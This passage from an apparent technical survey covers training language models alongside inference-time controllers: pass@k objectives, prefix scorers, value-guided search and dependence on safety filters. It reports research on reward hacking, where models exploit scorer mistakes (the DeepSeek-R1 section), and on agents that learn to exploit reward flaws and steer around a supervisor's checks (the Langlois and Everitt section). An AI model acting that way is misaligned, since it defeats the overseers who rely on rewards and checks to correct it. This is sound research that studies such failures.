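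Training for pass@k can also improve single answers (pass@1) on problems that the model can hardly solve. On easy puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, an abstract reasoning test, Gemma 2 9B reached a pass@1 of 2.0% with ordinary training and 26.7% when trained for k = 8. Ordinary training had stalled, while the pass@8 objective led the model to find correct answers it could learn from.

Barakat and colleagues show that training for pass@k can lower pass@1. The model uses the same weights for every problem, so an update that helps with a hard problem can make it worse at easy ones. Pass@k training puts much more emphasis on hard problems, and if their updates conflict with those for easy problems, pass@1 falls. In five runs with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, training for pass@8 raised pass@8 from 83.8% to 85.5% and lowered pass@1 from 70.1% to 67.7%. That is a bad tradeoff for any system that sometimes has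 time for only one answer. Barakat and colleagues suggest checking whether updates from low-success problems point against the average update for pass@1, and being cautious with large k.

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* avoids much of this conflict with a small change to the update. Instead of dividing by the number of rollouts or the standard deviation, the method, MaxRL, divides by the average reward of the group. With $T$ standing for roughly the number of rollouts, a problem's weight becomes

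$$\frac{1-(1-p)^T}{p},$$

which amounts to a mixture of pass@1, pass@2 and so on up to pass@T. With T = 16, the weight is 14.9 at a success rate of 1%, 2.0 at 50% and 1.0 at 99%. It never falls below 1, whereas the pass@8 weight is already down to 0.06 at 50%. This is probably why MaxRL doesn't sacrifice easy problems.

The experiments used Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on about 50,000 mathematics problems and tested on four benchmarks. MaxRL matched or beat GRPO with one sample, and it had higher pass@k than both GRPO and the untrained model in seven of the eight model-benchmark combinations. With a perfect selector, it needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples than GRPO to reach the same result. The method requires pass-or-fail rewards, so it doesn't directly suit a learned scorer.

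For code, the reward can often be the share of tests a program passes, which is finer than pass or fail. Bagirov and colleagues found this essential for their model. GRPO improved pass@1 with the finer reward, but pass@1 fell to 9.2% when the model was rewarded only for passing every test. They therefore optimise max@k, the expected highest reward among k answers, and extend the method to allow several updates from the same batch of rollouts. Their approach improved max@k by up to 3.7 points over other methods.

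### Training with fewer rollouts than samples

Pass@k training needs at least k rollouts per problem, which is impractical if the deployed system will draw hundreds. Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *What should post-training optimize?*, estimate the best of N answers from a much smaller group. They assume that the highest rewards follow the upper tail of a normal distribution, and predict the best reward as

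$$\text{mean of the top rewards} + c \times \text{their standard deviation},$$

where $c$ depends on N and on how large a share of the rewards counts as the top. For N = 64 and the top quarter, $c$ is about 2.2. If those rewards have a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the predicted best is about 3.1. The update then reinforces only the answers in the top group, with extra weight on the highest.

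On instruction-following tasks, this method improved best-of-N results over GRPO and other methods that train for several samples. But the prediction depends on the shape of the tail, so it doesn't apply to pass-or-fail rewards. The method also concentrates training on the answers that the scorer rates highest, which may include some it overrates. It makes sense to have a person or a stricter test check a sample of those answers before training on them.

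## Training a model alongside a prefix scorer or search

A prefix scorer predicts how an unfinished answer will turn out, which depends on the model that will finish it, so training that model can make the scorer's predictions wrong. Best-of-N selectors instead score finished answers, whose quality doesn't depend on which model wrote them. Training and the prefix scorer can also both push the output towards the same reward, and their combined effect can be too strong.

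### Controlled decoding

Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, leave the language model's weights fixed and steer its output with a prefix scorer. The scorer estimates the value of a prefix, which is the average reward of the finished answer if the base model writes the rest:

$$V(x, y_{\le t}) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{rest} \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[r(x,y)\right]$$

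The future validity $F$ from earlier is a value of this kind, with a reward of 1 for valid outputs and 0 for all others. Training the scorer takes three steps:

1. The base model writes complete answers to many prompts.
2. A reward function scores each finished answer.
3. The training program cuts each answer after every token and trains the scorer to predict the final reward from each prefix.

This version, CD-FUDGE, usually learns from a single continuation of each prefix, so its targets are noisy. In step 3, a second version, CD-Q, sets the target for an unfinished prefix to the average of the scorer's own predictions for every possible next token, weighted by the base model's probabilities. The actual reward is used only at the last token, and repeated updates carry it back towards the start. When the reward was the length of the answer, CD-Q's predictions were much less noisy than CD-FUDGE's.

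The controller can use the scorer to reweight tokens:

$$\pi^C(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\, e^{\lambda V(x, y_{\le t})}$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the controller's strength. Suppose the scorer predicts that the support agent's case will end well with probability 0.5 after `lookup_order`, 0.6 after `escalate_case`, 0.9 after `ask_clarify` and 0.1 after `deny_request`. With $\lambda = 2$, the controller raises the probability of `ask_clarify` from 0.142 to 0.262 and lowers that of `lookup_order` from 0.637 to 0.527.

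The controller can also rank blocks of text. The base model generates K continuations of M tokens each, the controller keeps the highest-scoring one, and the process repeats until the answer ends. This generates about as many tokens as best-of-K, but the first text is ready after M tokens. A smaller K can also be enough, because the controller chooses many times per answer. With length as the reward, choosing among 6 blocks at a time did about as well as choosing among 50 whole answers.

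On helpful and harmless dialogue, reweighting tokens did little better than ordinary training, while ranking blocks gave a clear improvement. Best-of-K still won more comparisons at the same drift from the base model, possibly because the scorers agreed with human preferences on only 63% of test pairs, compared with 71% for the reward model used to train them.

Mudgal and colleagues then took the scorer they had trained on PaLM 2-XXS, a very small Google model, and used it without retraining to control length with PaLM 2-S and to improve dialogue with PaLM 2-XS. In both cases, ranking blocks performed on par with best-of-K, so a scorer can remain useful when the base model changes.

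### How a scorer goes stale

Training a model alongside a prefix scorer can fail if the scorer's estimates become outdated. Suppose a mathematics problem can be started with algebra or geometry, and the scorer has learned how often the original model succeeds after each opening. If training then improves the model mostly at geometry, the scorer will underestimate the geometric opening and may favor algebra even when geometry now works better.

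| Opening | Original model succeeds | Trained model succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Algebraic | 60% | 70% |
| Geometric | 40% | 90% |

The model has improved on both openings, but the old scorer still ranks the algebraic one higher, so the pair succeeds 70% of the time. This is now worse than choosing an opening at random, which would succeed 80% of the time. An up-to-date scorer would give 90%.

A scorer that ranks blocks only has to put them in the right order, so it still makes the right choices if all its predictions are 20 points too low. Training harms those choices when it changes which prefixes lead to good answers. This probably helps explain why the transfer between PaLM models worked. The models belong to one family, and a model's skill affects the length or tone of a reply less than it affects the correctness of a long calculation.

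### Counting the same reward twice

A scorer can be perfectly up to date and still push too far. As in the first InfAlign equation, training with a drift penalty of strength $\beta$ ideally tilts the original probability of each whole answer by $e^{r/\beta}$. If the controller then multiplies by $e^{\lambda r}$, the two exponents add:

$$\pi_\theta^C(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{(1/\beta + \lambda)\, r(x,y)}$$

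The total tilt towards reward is therefore $1/\beta + \lambda$. For example, when both terms are 1 and the original model gives equal probability to two answers with rewards of 0 and 1, training alone raises the probability of the better answer from 50% to 73%, and adding the controller raises it to 88%.

The formula assumes that training has reached the optimum of its objective, that training and the controller use the same reward on the same scale, and that the controller tilts whole answers by exactly $e^{\lambda r}$. To do this one token at a time, the controller would have to multiply each token's probability by the average of $e^{\lambda r}$ over the trained model's possible continuations. Controlled decoding uses $e^{\lambda V}$, which is close to that average when $\lambda$ is small. A stale scorer breaks the third assumption even then, because its averages are over the old model's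 continuations.

A strong tilt, like a large N in best-of-N, favours answers that the reward overrates, so with an imperfect reward, 88% may not be better than 73%. In the example, adding the controller also triples the KL divergence from the original model, from 0.11 to 0.33. Mudgal and colleagues kept this divergence below 10 in their experiments because models beyond that point show clear signs of overfitting to the reward.

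The simplest remedy is to choose the total tilt first and then divide it between training and the controller. With $\beta = 2$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, the total tilt is 1 and the better answer's probability returns to 73%. Mudgal and colleagues tried such a division on dialogue. They first trained the model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and then added the old scorer. Training and the controller each contributed a divergence of about 2.5. The result was similar to using the controller alone at a total divergence of 5, but it needed 8 candidate blocks at a time instead of 32. The scorer was still useful after this modest amount of training, even though it had never learned from the DPO model's outputs.

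Adding the divergence caused by training to the divergence caused by the controller can understate the total drift. In the example with two answers, the trained model's divergence from the original is 0.11, and the controller's divergence from the trained model is 0.07, but the divergence of the trained model and controller together from the original is 0.33. Comparing their combined outputs directly with the original model is therefore safer.

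### Reusing the value model from reinforcement learning

PPO trains a value model together with the language model. Given a partial output, the value model predicts the reward that the current language model will earn, minus the remaining drift penalties, and PPO uses these predictions to calculate advantages. Because the value model keeps learning until training ends, it fits the final language model better than an older scorer would, but developers usually discard it.

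Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Don't throw away your value model!*, kept the value model and used it for Monte Carlo tree search, a method also used in Go programs. Their controller runs 50 simulations before writing each token. Each simulation follows promising tokens down a tree of possible continuations, adds a new prefix, scores it with the value model, and updates the estimates along the path. The controller then favours the token that the simulations visited most.

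One task was to continue a gloomy prompt in a positive tone. The PPO model succeeded 52% of the time alone and 87% with the search. Drawing 50 complete samples and keeping the one the value model ranked highest gave only 51%. Replacing the value model with the reward model lowered success and fluency, since reward models usually learn from finished text. Running PPO for four times as many additional steps didn't match the search either.

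The gain was much smaller for a helpful and harmless chatbot, where the average reward rose from 1.72 to 1.75. By a simple estimate, searching with 50 simulations per token also makes generation 100 times slower, although reusing parts of the tree reduces this. Many current projects have no value model to keep because they train with GRPO, which doesn't need one.

### Retraining the scorer on fresh rollouts

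Without a value model from training, the developer can build a scorer from the current model's outputs. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, did this for reasoning models, which may write more than 10,000 tokens before they answer. They used models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, all trained on outputs of the much larger DeepSeek-R1:

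1. For each of about 45,000 mathematics problems, models of four sizes wrote 14 chains of reasoning.
2. The program cut each chain at four random points, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model finished the solution from each cut.
3. A checker labelled each of the 56 results as correct, wrong or unfinished.
4. A scorer with 1.5 billion parameters learned to predict the label from every token of the completion.

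The method requires no definition of a reasoning step and no human labels. It discards problems on which all 56 attempts failed, about a tenth of the total.

During generation, the controller compares two continuations of each partial solution in blocks of 4,096 tokens and keeps the better one. A vote over the finished solutions, weighted by the scorer's ratings, then determines the answer. Smaller blocks gave worse results.

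The table compares this search with a plain majority vote. The scores are averages over four high-school competitions from 2024 and 2025, with 30 problems each.

| Size of model | Generations per problem | Majority vote | Guided search | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 256 | 39.7% | 45.7% | 6.0 |
| 7 billion | 128 | 50.5% | 56.4% | 5.9 |
| 14 billion | 64 | 59.6% | 61.0% | 1.4 |

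The scorer was trained only on the smallest model's completions, and the gain from search nearly disappeared with the largest model. On one of the four competitions, the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), search lowered the 14-billion-parameter model's score from 67.0% to 59.6%. Wang and colleagues suspect that this model's reasoning was too different from the scorer's training data, and they recommend training new scorers for more capable models. The number of generations also fell as model size increased, so the scorer's outdated training data may not explain the whole decline in gains.

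Scorers built for other kinds of text barely improved the smallest model's results. With two 7-billion-parameter scorers trained on ordinary step-by-step solutions, guided search reached 40.2% and 41.6%, only slightly above the majority vote.

### Whether the gain survives at equal compute

Each row of that table compares the two methods at about the same compute. The search generates roughly as many tokens as the independent samples would, and the scorer adds less than 1% more compute because it runs only at the end of each block. So the gain holds at roughly equal compute for the two smaller models, but for the largest it is too small to be sure of.

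Much of the gain comes from the vote. For the smallest model, voting over independent samples, weighted by the scorer's ratings, reached 43.2% without search. That accounts for 3.5 of the 6 points and leaves 2.5 for the search, a small difference on 120 problems. When the controller returned the top-rated solution instead of taking a vote, searching brought no clear benefit. The scorer's guidance did contribute something, since choosing blocks at random and voting in the same way did worse.

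The comparison leaves out the computation needed to build the scorer. The scorer's training data contained over 30 billion tokens, about as many as the smallest model generates for 10,000 problems at 256 generations each. The comparison also leaves out the option of using a larger model. A single answer from the 32-billion-parameter model in the same series was right 54.4% of the time, compared with 45.7% for the smallest model with guided search. If the answers are equally long, the larger model also uses roughly a twelfth of the computation. Guided search is more attractive when the larger model doesn't fit in memory, or when the developer already runs the best model available.

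*KARL* (2026) trains agents to answer research questions, then trains a value model on the trained agent's rollouts. On questions with short factual answers, weighting votes by the value model's scores beat both a plain majority vote and keeping only the top-rated answer. But all three methods chose among results of the same guided search, so the comparison doesn't show whether that search beats independent sampling with the same amount of compute.

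Search can also run during training, where it may need much shorter steps. *DeepSearch* (2025) builds tree search into reinforcement learning and extends the text by 256 tokens at a time, up to about 64 times. Longer steps left fewer branches and made the search less likely to find a correct solution.

### Alternating updates of model and scorer

Retraining the scorer once fixes the mismatch only until the model changes again. To keep improving both, a developer can alternate between searching for solutions with the current pair and training a new model and a new scorer on the results. *AlphaMath Almost Zero* (2024) found that performance generally improved with each round, whether or not the final system used search.

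*rStar-Math* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail four rounds of training with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 747,000 mathematics problems with known answers. The model writes each step of a solution as a short explanation with Python code, and the controller discards steps whose code doesn't run. Tree search then produces many solutions to each problem. A correct final answer adds 1 to the rating of every step that led to it, and a wrong one subtracts 1.

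The two best-rated correct solutions to each problem become examples for supervised fine-tuning. The scorer learns from pairs of steps, one with a high rating that led to a correct answer and one with a low rating that led to a wrong one. Guan and colleagues use pairs because the ratings can distinguish good steps from bad ones but are too noisy to serve as exact targets. They made one main change in each round:

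- **Round 1:** A 236-billion-parameter model generated the first solutions, with 8 searches per problem and no scorer. The scorer trained on this data was unreliable.
- **Round 2:** The new 7-billion-parameter model took over, with 16 searches per problem. This produced the first reliable scorer.
- **Round 3:** That scorer guided the search for new training solutions.
- **Round 4:** Problems that remained unsolved received 64 more searches, and up to 128 if necessary.

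The second column of the table gives the share of training problems solved in each round, and the next three give accuracy on MATH. To isolate the scorer's effect, Guan and colleagues also paired each round's scorer with the model from round 1.

| Round | Training problems solved | New model alone | New scorer, round 1 model | New model and new scorer | Both new, AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
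| 1 | 60.2% | 69.6% | 75.2% | 75.2% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 66.6% | 73.6% | 84.1% | 86.6% | 43.3% |
| 3 | 77.9% | 75.8% | 85.2% | 87.0% | 46.7% |
| 4 | 90.3% | 78.4% | 87.0% | 89.4% | 50.0% |

The biggest improvement came in round 2, mostly from the better scorer. With the model from round 1, the new scorer raised accuracy from 75.2% to 84.1%, and the new model added another 2.5 points. Even in round 4, replacing the model from round 1 with the latest one added only 2.4 points, so newer scorers worked well with an old model. Pairing an old scorer with the newest model would test for staleness more directly.

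Later rounds also used more computation, so the gains don't come from alternation alone. After round 4, Guan and colleagues checked 20 of the unsolved problems by hand and found that 19 had wrong reference answers, so they ran no more rounds.

### Why the approach failed for DeepSeek-R1

In the same month, DeepSeek released a reasoning model trained without search. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two failed attempts from early in the project. One used a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. DeepSeek found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step was correct. The language model also learned to exploit the scorer's mistakes, and retraining the scorer complicated the process. The benefits were small compared with the extra computation.

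The other attempt was similar to rStar-Math. DeepSeek used a value model to guide a tree search for answers, trained both the language model and the value model on the results, and repeated the process. Text has far more possible continuations than a game of chess, so DeepSeek limited how far the search could extend each branch, which could leave it stuck with mediocre solutions. The value model's errors affected every step of the search, and DeepSeek could not train it well enough for the two models to keep improving.

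DeepSeek gives no measurements for either attempt and warns that its failures don't prove the methods unworkable. rStar-Math had easier conditions because its solutions consisted of fairly short steps with executable code, whereas DeepSeek-R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of free-form reasoning per problem on a set of 2024 competitions. Wang and colleagues avoided most of the difficulties by doing without steps and using the scorer only while the model generated text, so the model could not learn to exploit it. DeepSeek also considers scorers useful for ranking answers and guiding search during generation.

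The simpler approach also produced better small models. A 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's outputs scored 92.8% on MATH and 55.5% on AIME 2024 with a single answer per problem. rStar-Math scored 90.0% and 53.3% with a model of the same size and 64 search paths. The fine-tuned model had a much stronger teacher, so this doesn't show that search is useless. But a developer who can obtain solutions from a strong reasoning model should probably try fine-tuning on them before building an alternating system.

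### Training a model to ask for guidance

The controllers described so far intervene at fixed points, whether or not the model needs help. *Knowledge Distillation with Training Wheels* (Liu, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2025) trains a small model to decide when to call a larger one. When the small model outputs a special token, the large model supplies the next token. The prompt limits how many tokens the large model can supply, from none to half of the total.

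Training has two phases. In the first, the program compares the two models' next-token distributions along texts the large model generated. If the budget is 10% and a text has 50 tokens, the small model learns to request help at the 5 positions where the distributions differ most, and to imitate the large model everywhere else.

The second phase also trains the small model on its own outputs, using reinforcement learning, because its mistakes lead to situations that never occur in the large model's texts. The small model receives a higher reward for tokens to which the large model assigns a higher probability, and a penalty for each request. With a request limit of 10% and a penalty weight of 1, each token the small model writes itself adds 0.1 to the reward and each request subtracts 0.9, so the two cancel out when exactly one step in ten is a request. Training raises the penalty weight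 when the model exceeds the limit and lowers it when the model stays within it.

Liu and colleagues compared their method with a form of speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and a large one checks them all. On German-to-English translation, their method was up to about 25% faster at the same quality. On summaries, it had settings that were faster than any speculative decoding could reach, but it had no advantage at slower, higher-quality settings. Both models came from the FLAN-T5 family, which is old and small by current standards, so the result may not carry over to long reasoning.

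The large model only has to choose a good next token, so it doesn't need to predict how the small model will finish. But if later training improves the small model without the large one present, the small model may keep requesting tokens it could now write correctly, and the developer would have to repeat the second phase.

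## Whether the model adapts to the controller, ignores it or depends on it

A model can learn to work well with a controller and still behave badly without it. Controller dependence is the drop in performance or safety when a model trained with a controller runs without it. It matters if the controller might fail, or if someone might later switch it off to save time. This dependence can develop even if the controller lets no bad output through during training.

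### A filter that hides mistakes

Suppose a model proposes a safe action half the time and an unsafe one the other half. A filter, which is a controller that checks each proposed action, replaces every unsafe action with the safe one. Every rollout then earns a reward of 1, so every advantage is zero and training leaves the model at 50/50. If the filter fails, half of the model's actions are unsafe. A mask that permits only the safe action leads to the same result.

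With a penalty of 0.2 for each intervention, a safe proposal still gets a reward of 1, but an unsafe one gets 0.8 instead of 1, so training makes unsafe proposals less likely. This effect weakens as the model improves, because fewer groups of rollouts contain an intervention to learn from. When the model proposes the unsafe action only 1% of the time, about 8% of groups of eight rollouts contain an intervention.

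The usual penalty for drifting from the reference model also limits the improvement. If the reference model is the original 50/50 model, the intervention penalty is 0.2 and the drift penalty has strength β = 0.1, the best policy makes the unsafe action $e^{-0.2/0.1}$, or 0.135, times as probable as the safe one, so the model still proposes it 12% of the time. Raising the intervention penalty to 0.5 would reduce this to 0.7%.

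Penalising blocked attempts can teach the model to avoid useful safe actions when the filter is overcautious. Suppose a third action is safe and earns 1.1, but the filter wrongly blocks it half the time, and the model can't predict when. A blocked attempt earns 1, because the filter substitutes the ordinary safe action. Without a penalty, the third action earns 1.05 on average, so training favours it. With a penalty of 0.2, it averages 0.95, and the model learns to give it up even where the filter would have allowed it. Any penalty above 0.1 has this effect.

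### When a learner takes the controller into account

Reinforcement learning theory normally assumes that the environment carries out the action the policy picks. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, drop this assumption. Their modified-action Markov decision process adds a function $P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$, the probability that action $a$ takes effect in state $s$ when the policy is $\pi$. For a language model, the state is the prompt and the text generated so far. One of their examples is a constraint that sets the probability of forbidden actions to zero and rescales the rest, so their model covers token masks.

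They show that what a learner does about the modification depends on the objective it optimises:

| Objective | Example algorithm | Treatment of the controller |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise the average reward that results | Evolution strategies | Accounts for it |
| Value each action as if the best possible action will follow | Q-learning | Ignores it |
| Value each action as if the policy's own next choice will take effect | Virtual Sarsa | Ignores it |
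| Value each action using the next action that really takes effect | Empirical Sarsa | Accounts for later modifications but not for the current one |

Evolution strategies try out many variants of a policy and keep changes that raise the total reward. That reward already includes the controller's effects, so the best policy under this objective is the best one for use with the controller (Proposition 1). Q-learning instead looks for values $Q$ that satisfy

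$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right],$$

where $R$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. $P_A$ doesn't appear in this equation, so its solution is the best policy for an environment with no controller (Proposition 2). The same holds for virtual Sarsa (Proposition 3). Under empirical Sarsa, the values are those of the actions that really take effect (Proposition 4), but the policy then picks the highest-valued action as if nothing could modify that choice. This objective sometimes has no solution at all.

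The convergence proof for Q-learning requires the learner to keep experiencing every action in every state. A strict mask stops forbidden actions from taking effect, so the proof doesn't cover Q-learning under such a mask. In the simplest version of Q-learning, which stores a separate value for each action in each state, the values of forbidden actions would stay at their arbitrary starting points.

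Langlois and Everitt tested all four algorithms in small environments. In one, an agent crosses a grid and can drink a bottle of whisky on the way, which earns a small reward but makes many of its later actions random. Agents trained with Q-learning and virtual Sarsa drank the whisky, while those trained with empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies avoided it.

In another environment, the agent chooses between a real task and a simulated one. In either, it can do the task properly or exploit a flaw in the reward for an extra point. A supervisor checks what the agent would do in simulation. If the agent would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent loses 3 points. In all 100 training runs, Q-learning and virtual Sarsa learned to choose the real task and try to exploit the flaw, so the supervisor kept stopping them. Empirical Sarsa chose the simulated task,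 where the supervisor doesn't intervene. Evolution strategies earned the most. In general, a learner that accounts for a controller may also learn to work against it. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning's low score has an advantage because it makes the faulty reward obvious to the supervisor.

The outcome also depends on which action the training program records. If it recorded the action the agent picked instead of the one that took effect, Q-learning would treat the whisky's effects as part of the environment and learn to avoid the whisky.

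### Which result applies to language models

The four propositions don't cover policy gradients, the family of methods that includes PPO and GRPO, so applying the propositions to language models requires some inference. When the update uses masked probabilities, the policy gradient is the exact gradient of the average reward of the model and mask together (see the section on computing the update). Proposition 1 is therefore the relevant one, and the model should adapt to the controller. Updates that use unmasked probabilities on masked rollouts don't exactly match any of the four objectives.

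A filter that replaces actions after the model has picked them can also fit Proposition 1, if the program credits each reward to the action the model proposed. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes software that can either mask actions before the choice or replace them afterwards. Replacement works with any training algorithm but can bias the learning signal, while masking needs an algorithm that accepts masks.

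A model can adapt to a controller and still depend on it, because training shapes the model's behaviour only where that behaviour changes the reward. Proposition 1 describes policies that earn the most reward with the controller on. In the first filter example, with no penalty, every policy earns this maximum, including one that always proposes the unsafe action.

The experiment closest to a token mask is Huang and Ontañón's comparison of masked and unmasked updates in a strategy game that lasts up to 200 steps. They also took agents trained with masked updates and ran them without the mask.

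| Map | Score with mask | Score without mask | Invalid unit selections per game without mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40.0 | 33.5 | 64 |
| 10 × 10 | 40.0 | 25.9 | 129 |
| 16 × 16 | 40.0 | 17.3 | 165 |
| 24 × 24 | 40.0 | 17.4 | 150 |

On the larger maps, where far more of the possible actions are invalid, the agents depended more on the mask but still kept some skill without it. Agents trained with penalties instead of a mask scored at most 1.0 on the three larger maps, but on the smallest map the right penalty worked as well as the mask. Huang and Ontañón didn't remove the mask from agents trained with unmasked updates. Those agents might depend on it less.

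### Experiments with safety filters

Roboticists have studied dependence more than language-model researchers have, because a robot's controller often has to prevent collisions and falls. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) trained a simulated drone to fly a figure of eight. The position limits are 5% tighter than the path, so following the path exactly would violate them. The filter uses a model of the drone's motion to plan ahead, and if a proposed action could lead to a violation, it makes the smallest correction that keeps the drone safe.

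Some drones trained with PPO alone and others with the filter on. With the filter, every flight started from a state that the filter could keep safe, and the reward fell by α times the squared size of each correction. The table gives the average return, out of a maximum of 250.

| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| No filter, best penalty for violations | 210.3 | 222.2 |
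| Filter, α = 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, α = 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, α = 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, α = 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

Adding the filter to a drone that had trained without one lowered its return by 22 points. Training with the filter recovered 14 of those points, and training without it but penalising violations recovered 10. The 4-point difference is small compared with the standard deviation between runs, which was about 14. On a real drone, training with the filter raised the return from 263.5 to 316.1, while the penalty alone raised it to 311.7.

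The filter had clearer benefits during training. It cut violations from 83% of training steps to 0.2%, which matters if the training uses real hardware. Drones that trained with the filter and safe starting states also needed 2.5 times fewer steps to pass a return of 200, although filtering made each step about five times slower.

With a small penalty, the trained drone could hardly fly without the filter. With α = 10, its average return was the same with and without the filter, but the standard deviation rose from 14 with the filter to 50 without it, so some unfiltered flights went badly. Even at α = 100, the drone broke the limits without the filter. A large penalty can therefore stop the drone from depending on the filter for performance while leaving it somewhat dependent on the filter for safety. The large penalty also lowered the return with the filter on by 12 points from its peak.

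Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, were more successful at removing the filter. They trained a humanoid robot in simulation with a filter and an extra reward for proposing actions that already satisfied the filter's safety condition. The real robot then avoided obstacles and climbed stairs with no filter running. They wanted to remove the filter because humanoids have little time and computing power for each decision, and noisy sensors make a filter less reliable.

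Differences between the tasks probably explain part of the disagreement. The drone's reward favoured positions that the filter forbade, so without the filter it had an incentive to break the limits. A humanoid that hits an obstacle or misses a stair usually fails at its task too, so the task and the safety rule favour much the same behaviour. Requiring a language model to produce valid JSON is more like the humanoid's case, since a program can't use broken JSON. A rule against disclosing private information may be more like the drone's case, if users prefer answers that disclose more.

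A larger study, *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022), covered 880 agents in 88 configurations. Agents trained with a filter sometimes came to depend on it, and the type of filter affected how often this happened. The most effective configurations for training safe agents used penalties, and reward design generally mattered more than safe exploration. Using a filter during training helped PPO more than it helped soft actor-critic, an algorithm that also learns from older data.

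*Learning When to Act* (2026), however, found that its safety reward couldn't replace the filter. It trained policies to control systems such as a pendulum and a drone while acting as seldom as possible, and the policies with the filter needed 1.27 to 1.84 times fewer control steps.

### What the theorems assume

Researchers also disagree about whether a filter limits how good a policy can become. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that a perfect filter doesn't. They start from the largest set of states in which the agent can still avoid failure forever. A perfect filter $\phi(s,a)$ takes a state and a proposed action and meets two conditions:

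1. Its output always keeps the agent inside that set.
2. If the proposed action already does so, the filter leaves it unchanged.

Every safe policy passes through such a filter unchanged, so the best safe policy is still available to the learner. Everything that comes out of the filter is safe, so no filtered policy can beat the best safe one. The best filtered policy is therefore as good as the best safe policy. If training gets within ε of the best return in the filtered environment, the policy and filter together are within ε of the best safe policy's return. The policy needs no penalty and no information about the filter.

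For text, the two conditions roughly describe a sound and complete checker. The first keeps the output from reaching a dead end, and the second keeps every valid continuation available. The argument should therefore also apply to a complete grammar mask, as long as a length limit doesn't cut valid outputs short. Biagiola and colleagues used an incomplete TypeScript checker, which breaks the second condition, and Qwen2.5-32B did better without it even after training.

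The theorem also assumes that every run starts in the safe set, that rewards are bounded, and that neither the environment nor the filter changes over time. It describes what training can eventually reach, but not how long that takes. Language-model training usually stops well short of the optimum, and a drift penalty changes the optimum. The theorem assumes the same filter stays on after training, so it doesn't address whether the model comes to depend on the filter.

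Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car with two kinds of filter. One used learned values to predict whether an action was safe. It allowed some violations, but fewer than occurred when training without a filter. The other simulated the proposed action followed by a fallback manoeuvre, and permitted the action only if the car could reach a known safe state, such as a stop. It allowed no violations. Policies trained with either filter matched or beat the returns of unfiltered methods.

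In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) extend the theorem to games between two robots. In the game they tested, two four-legged robots each try to reach the other's end of a small field, and a robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. They prove that if both filters are perfect, an equilibrium of the filtered game is also an equilibrium of the original game among safe strategies, so neither robot could gain by switching to a different safe strategy. The result also requires both robots to play safely.

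Their simulated tournament compared training with a filter to adding the same filter after training. In the asymmetric game, one robot attacks and the other defends. The table gives win rates.

| Training | Symmetric, no filter | Symmetric, filter in play | Asymmetric, no filter | Asymmetric, filter in play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the filter | not included | 76.5% | not included | 77.5% |
| Game ends at a violation | 56.0% | 51.3% | 68.1% | 46.0% |
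| Penalty for violations | 52.8% | 53.5% | 51.4% | 41.6% |
| Fixed limit on violations | 37.6% | 40.5% | 22.3% | 30.6% |
| Penalty that adapts to a limit | 37.2% | 44.6% | 63.0% | 49.5% |

Adding the filter after training made all four methods safer in the symmetric game. In the asymmetric game, it made three of the four safer but also lowered three of the four win rates. Wu and colleagues explain that these robots kept proposing actions that the filter had to correct. Training with the filter avoided much of this, though the learned filter was imperfect and the robot still committed a violation in about a tenth of games. The tournament didn't include this robot without its filter, so the results show the benefit of training them together but not how much the robot came to depend on the filter.

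Each assumption about the filter can fail if the filter is learned:

| Assumption | How a learned filter can break it |
|---|---|
| It never permits an action that leads to failure | It underestimates some risks |
| It leaves every safe action unchanged | It blocks or alters some safe actions |
| It stays the same throughout training | The developer retrains it as the policy changes |
| Every run starts where failure is avoidable | The filter misjudges which starting states are safe |

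In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained a filter and a policy together, and they note that the theorem doesn't guarantee anything for their learned filter. On a task in which a simulated car drives in a circle, training the policy through the filter still raised the average return from 9.0 to 19.2, though the share of safe runs fell from 100% to 98.4%. When they froze the finished filter and trained a new policy through it, the return was 18.5. A good filter can therefore be reused with a new policy, provided that the new policy also trains with it.

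### How far this applies to language models

All these experiments on dependence used small simulated environments or robots, so they are only indirect evidence about language models. Most of the agents also learned their tasks from scratch. A language model has usually been trained on a great deal of valid JSON and working code before a controller is added, so it may depend on a mask less than these agents did. This earlier training helps less when the model has to write in an unfamiliar notation.

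A direct test would train a model with the mask on and then compare its results with and without it. The language-model experiments described earlier do only part of this. Biagiola and colleagues ran their trained models with and without the mask, but rewarded unmasked programs during training. GrammarRL trained with the mask on, but the scores given earlier all come from masked generation.

### Three ways to train with the controller

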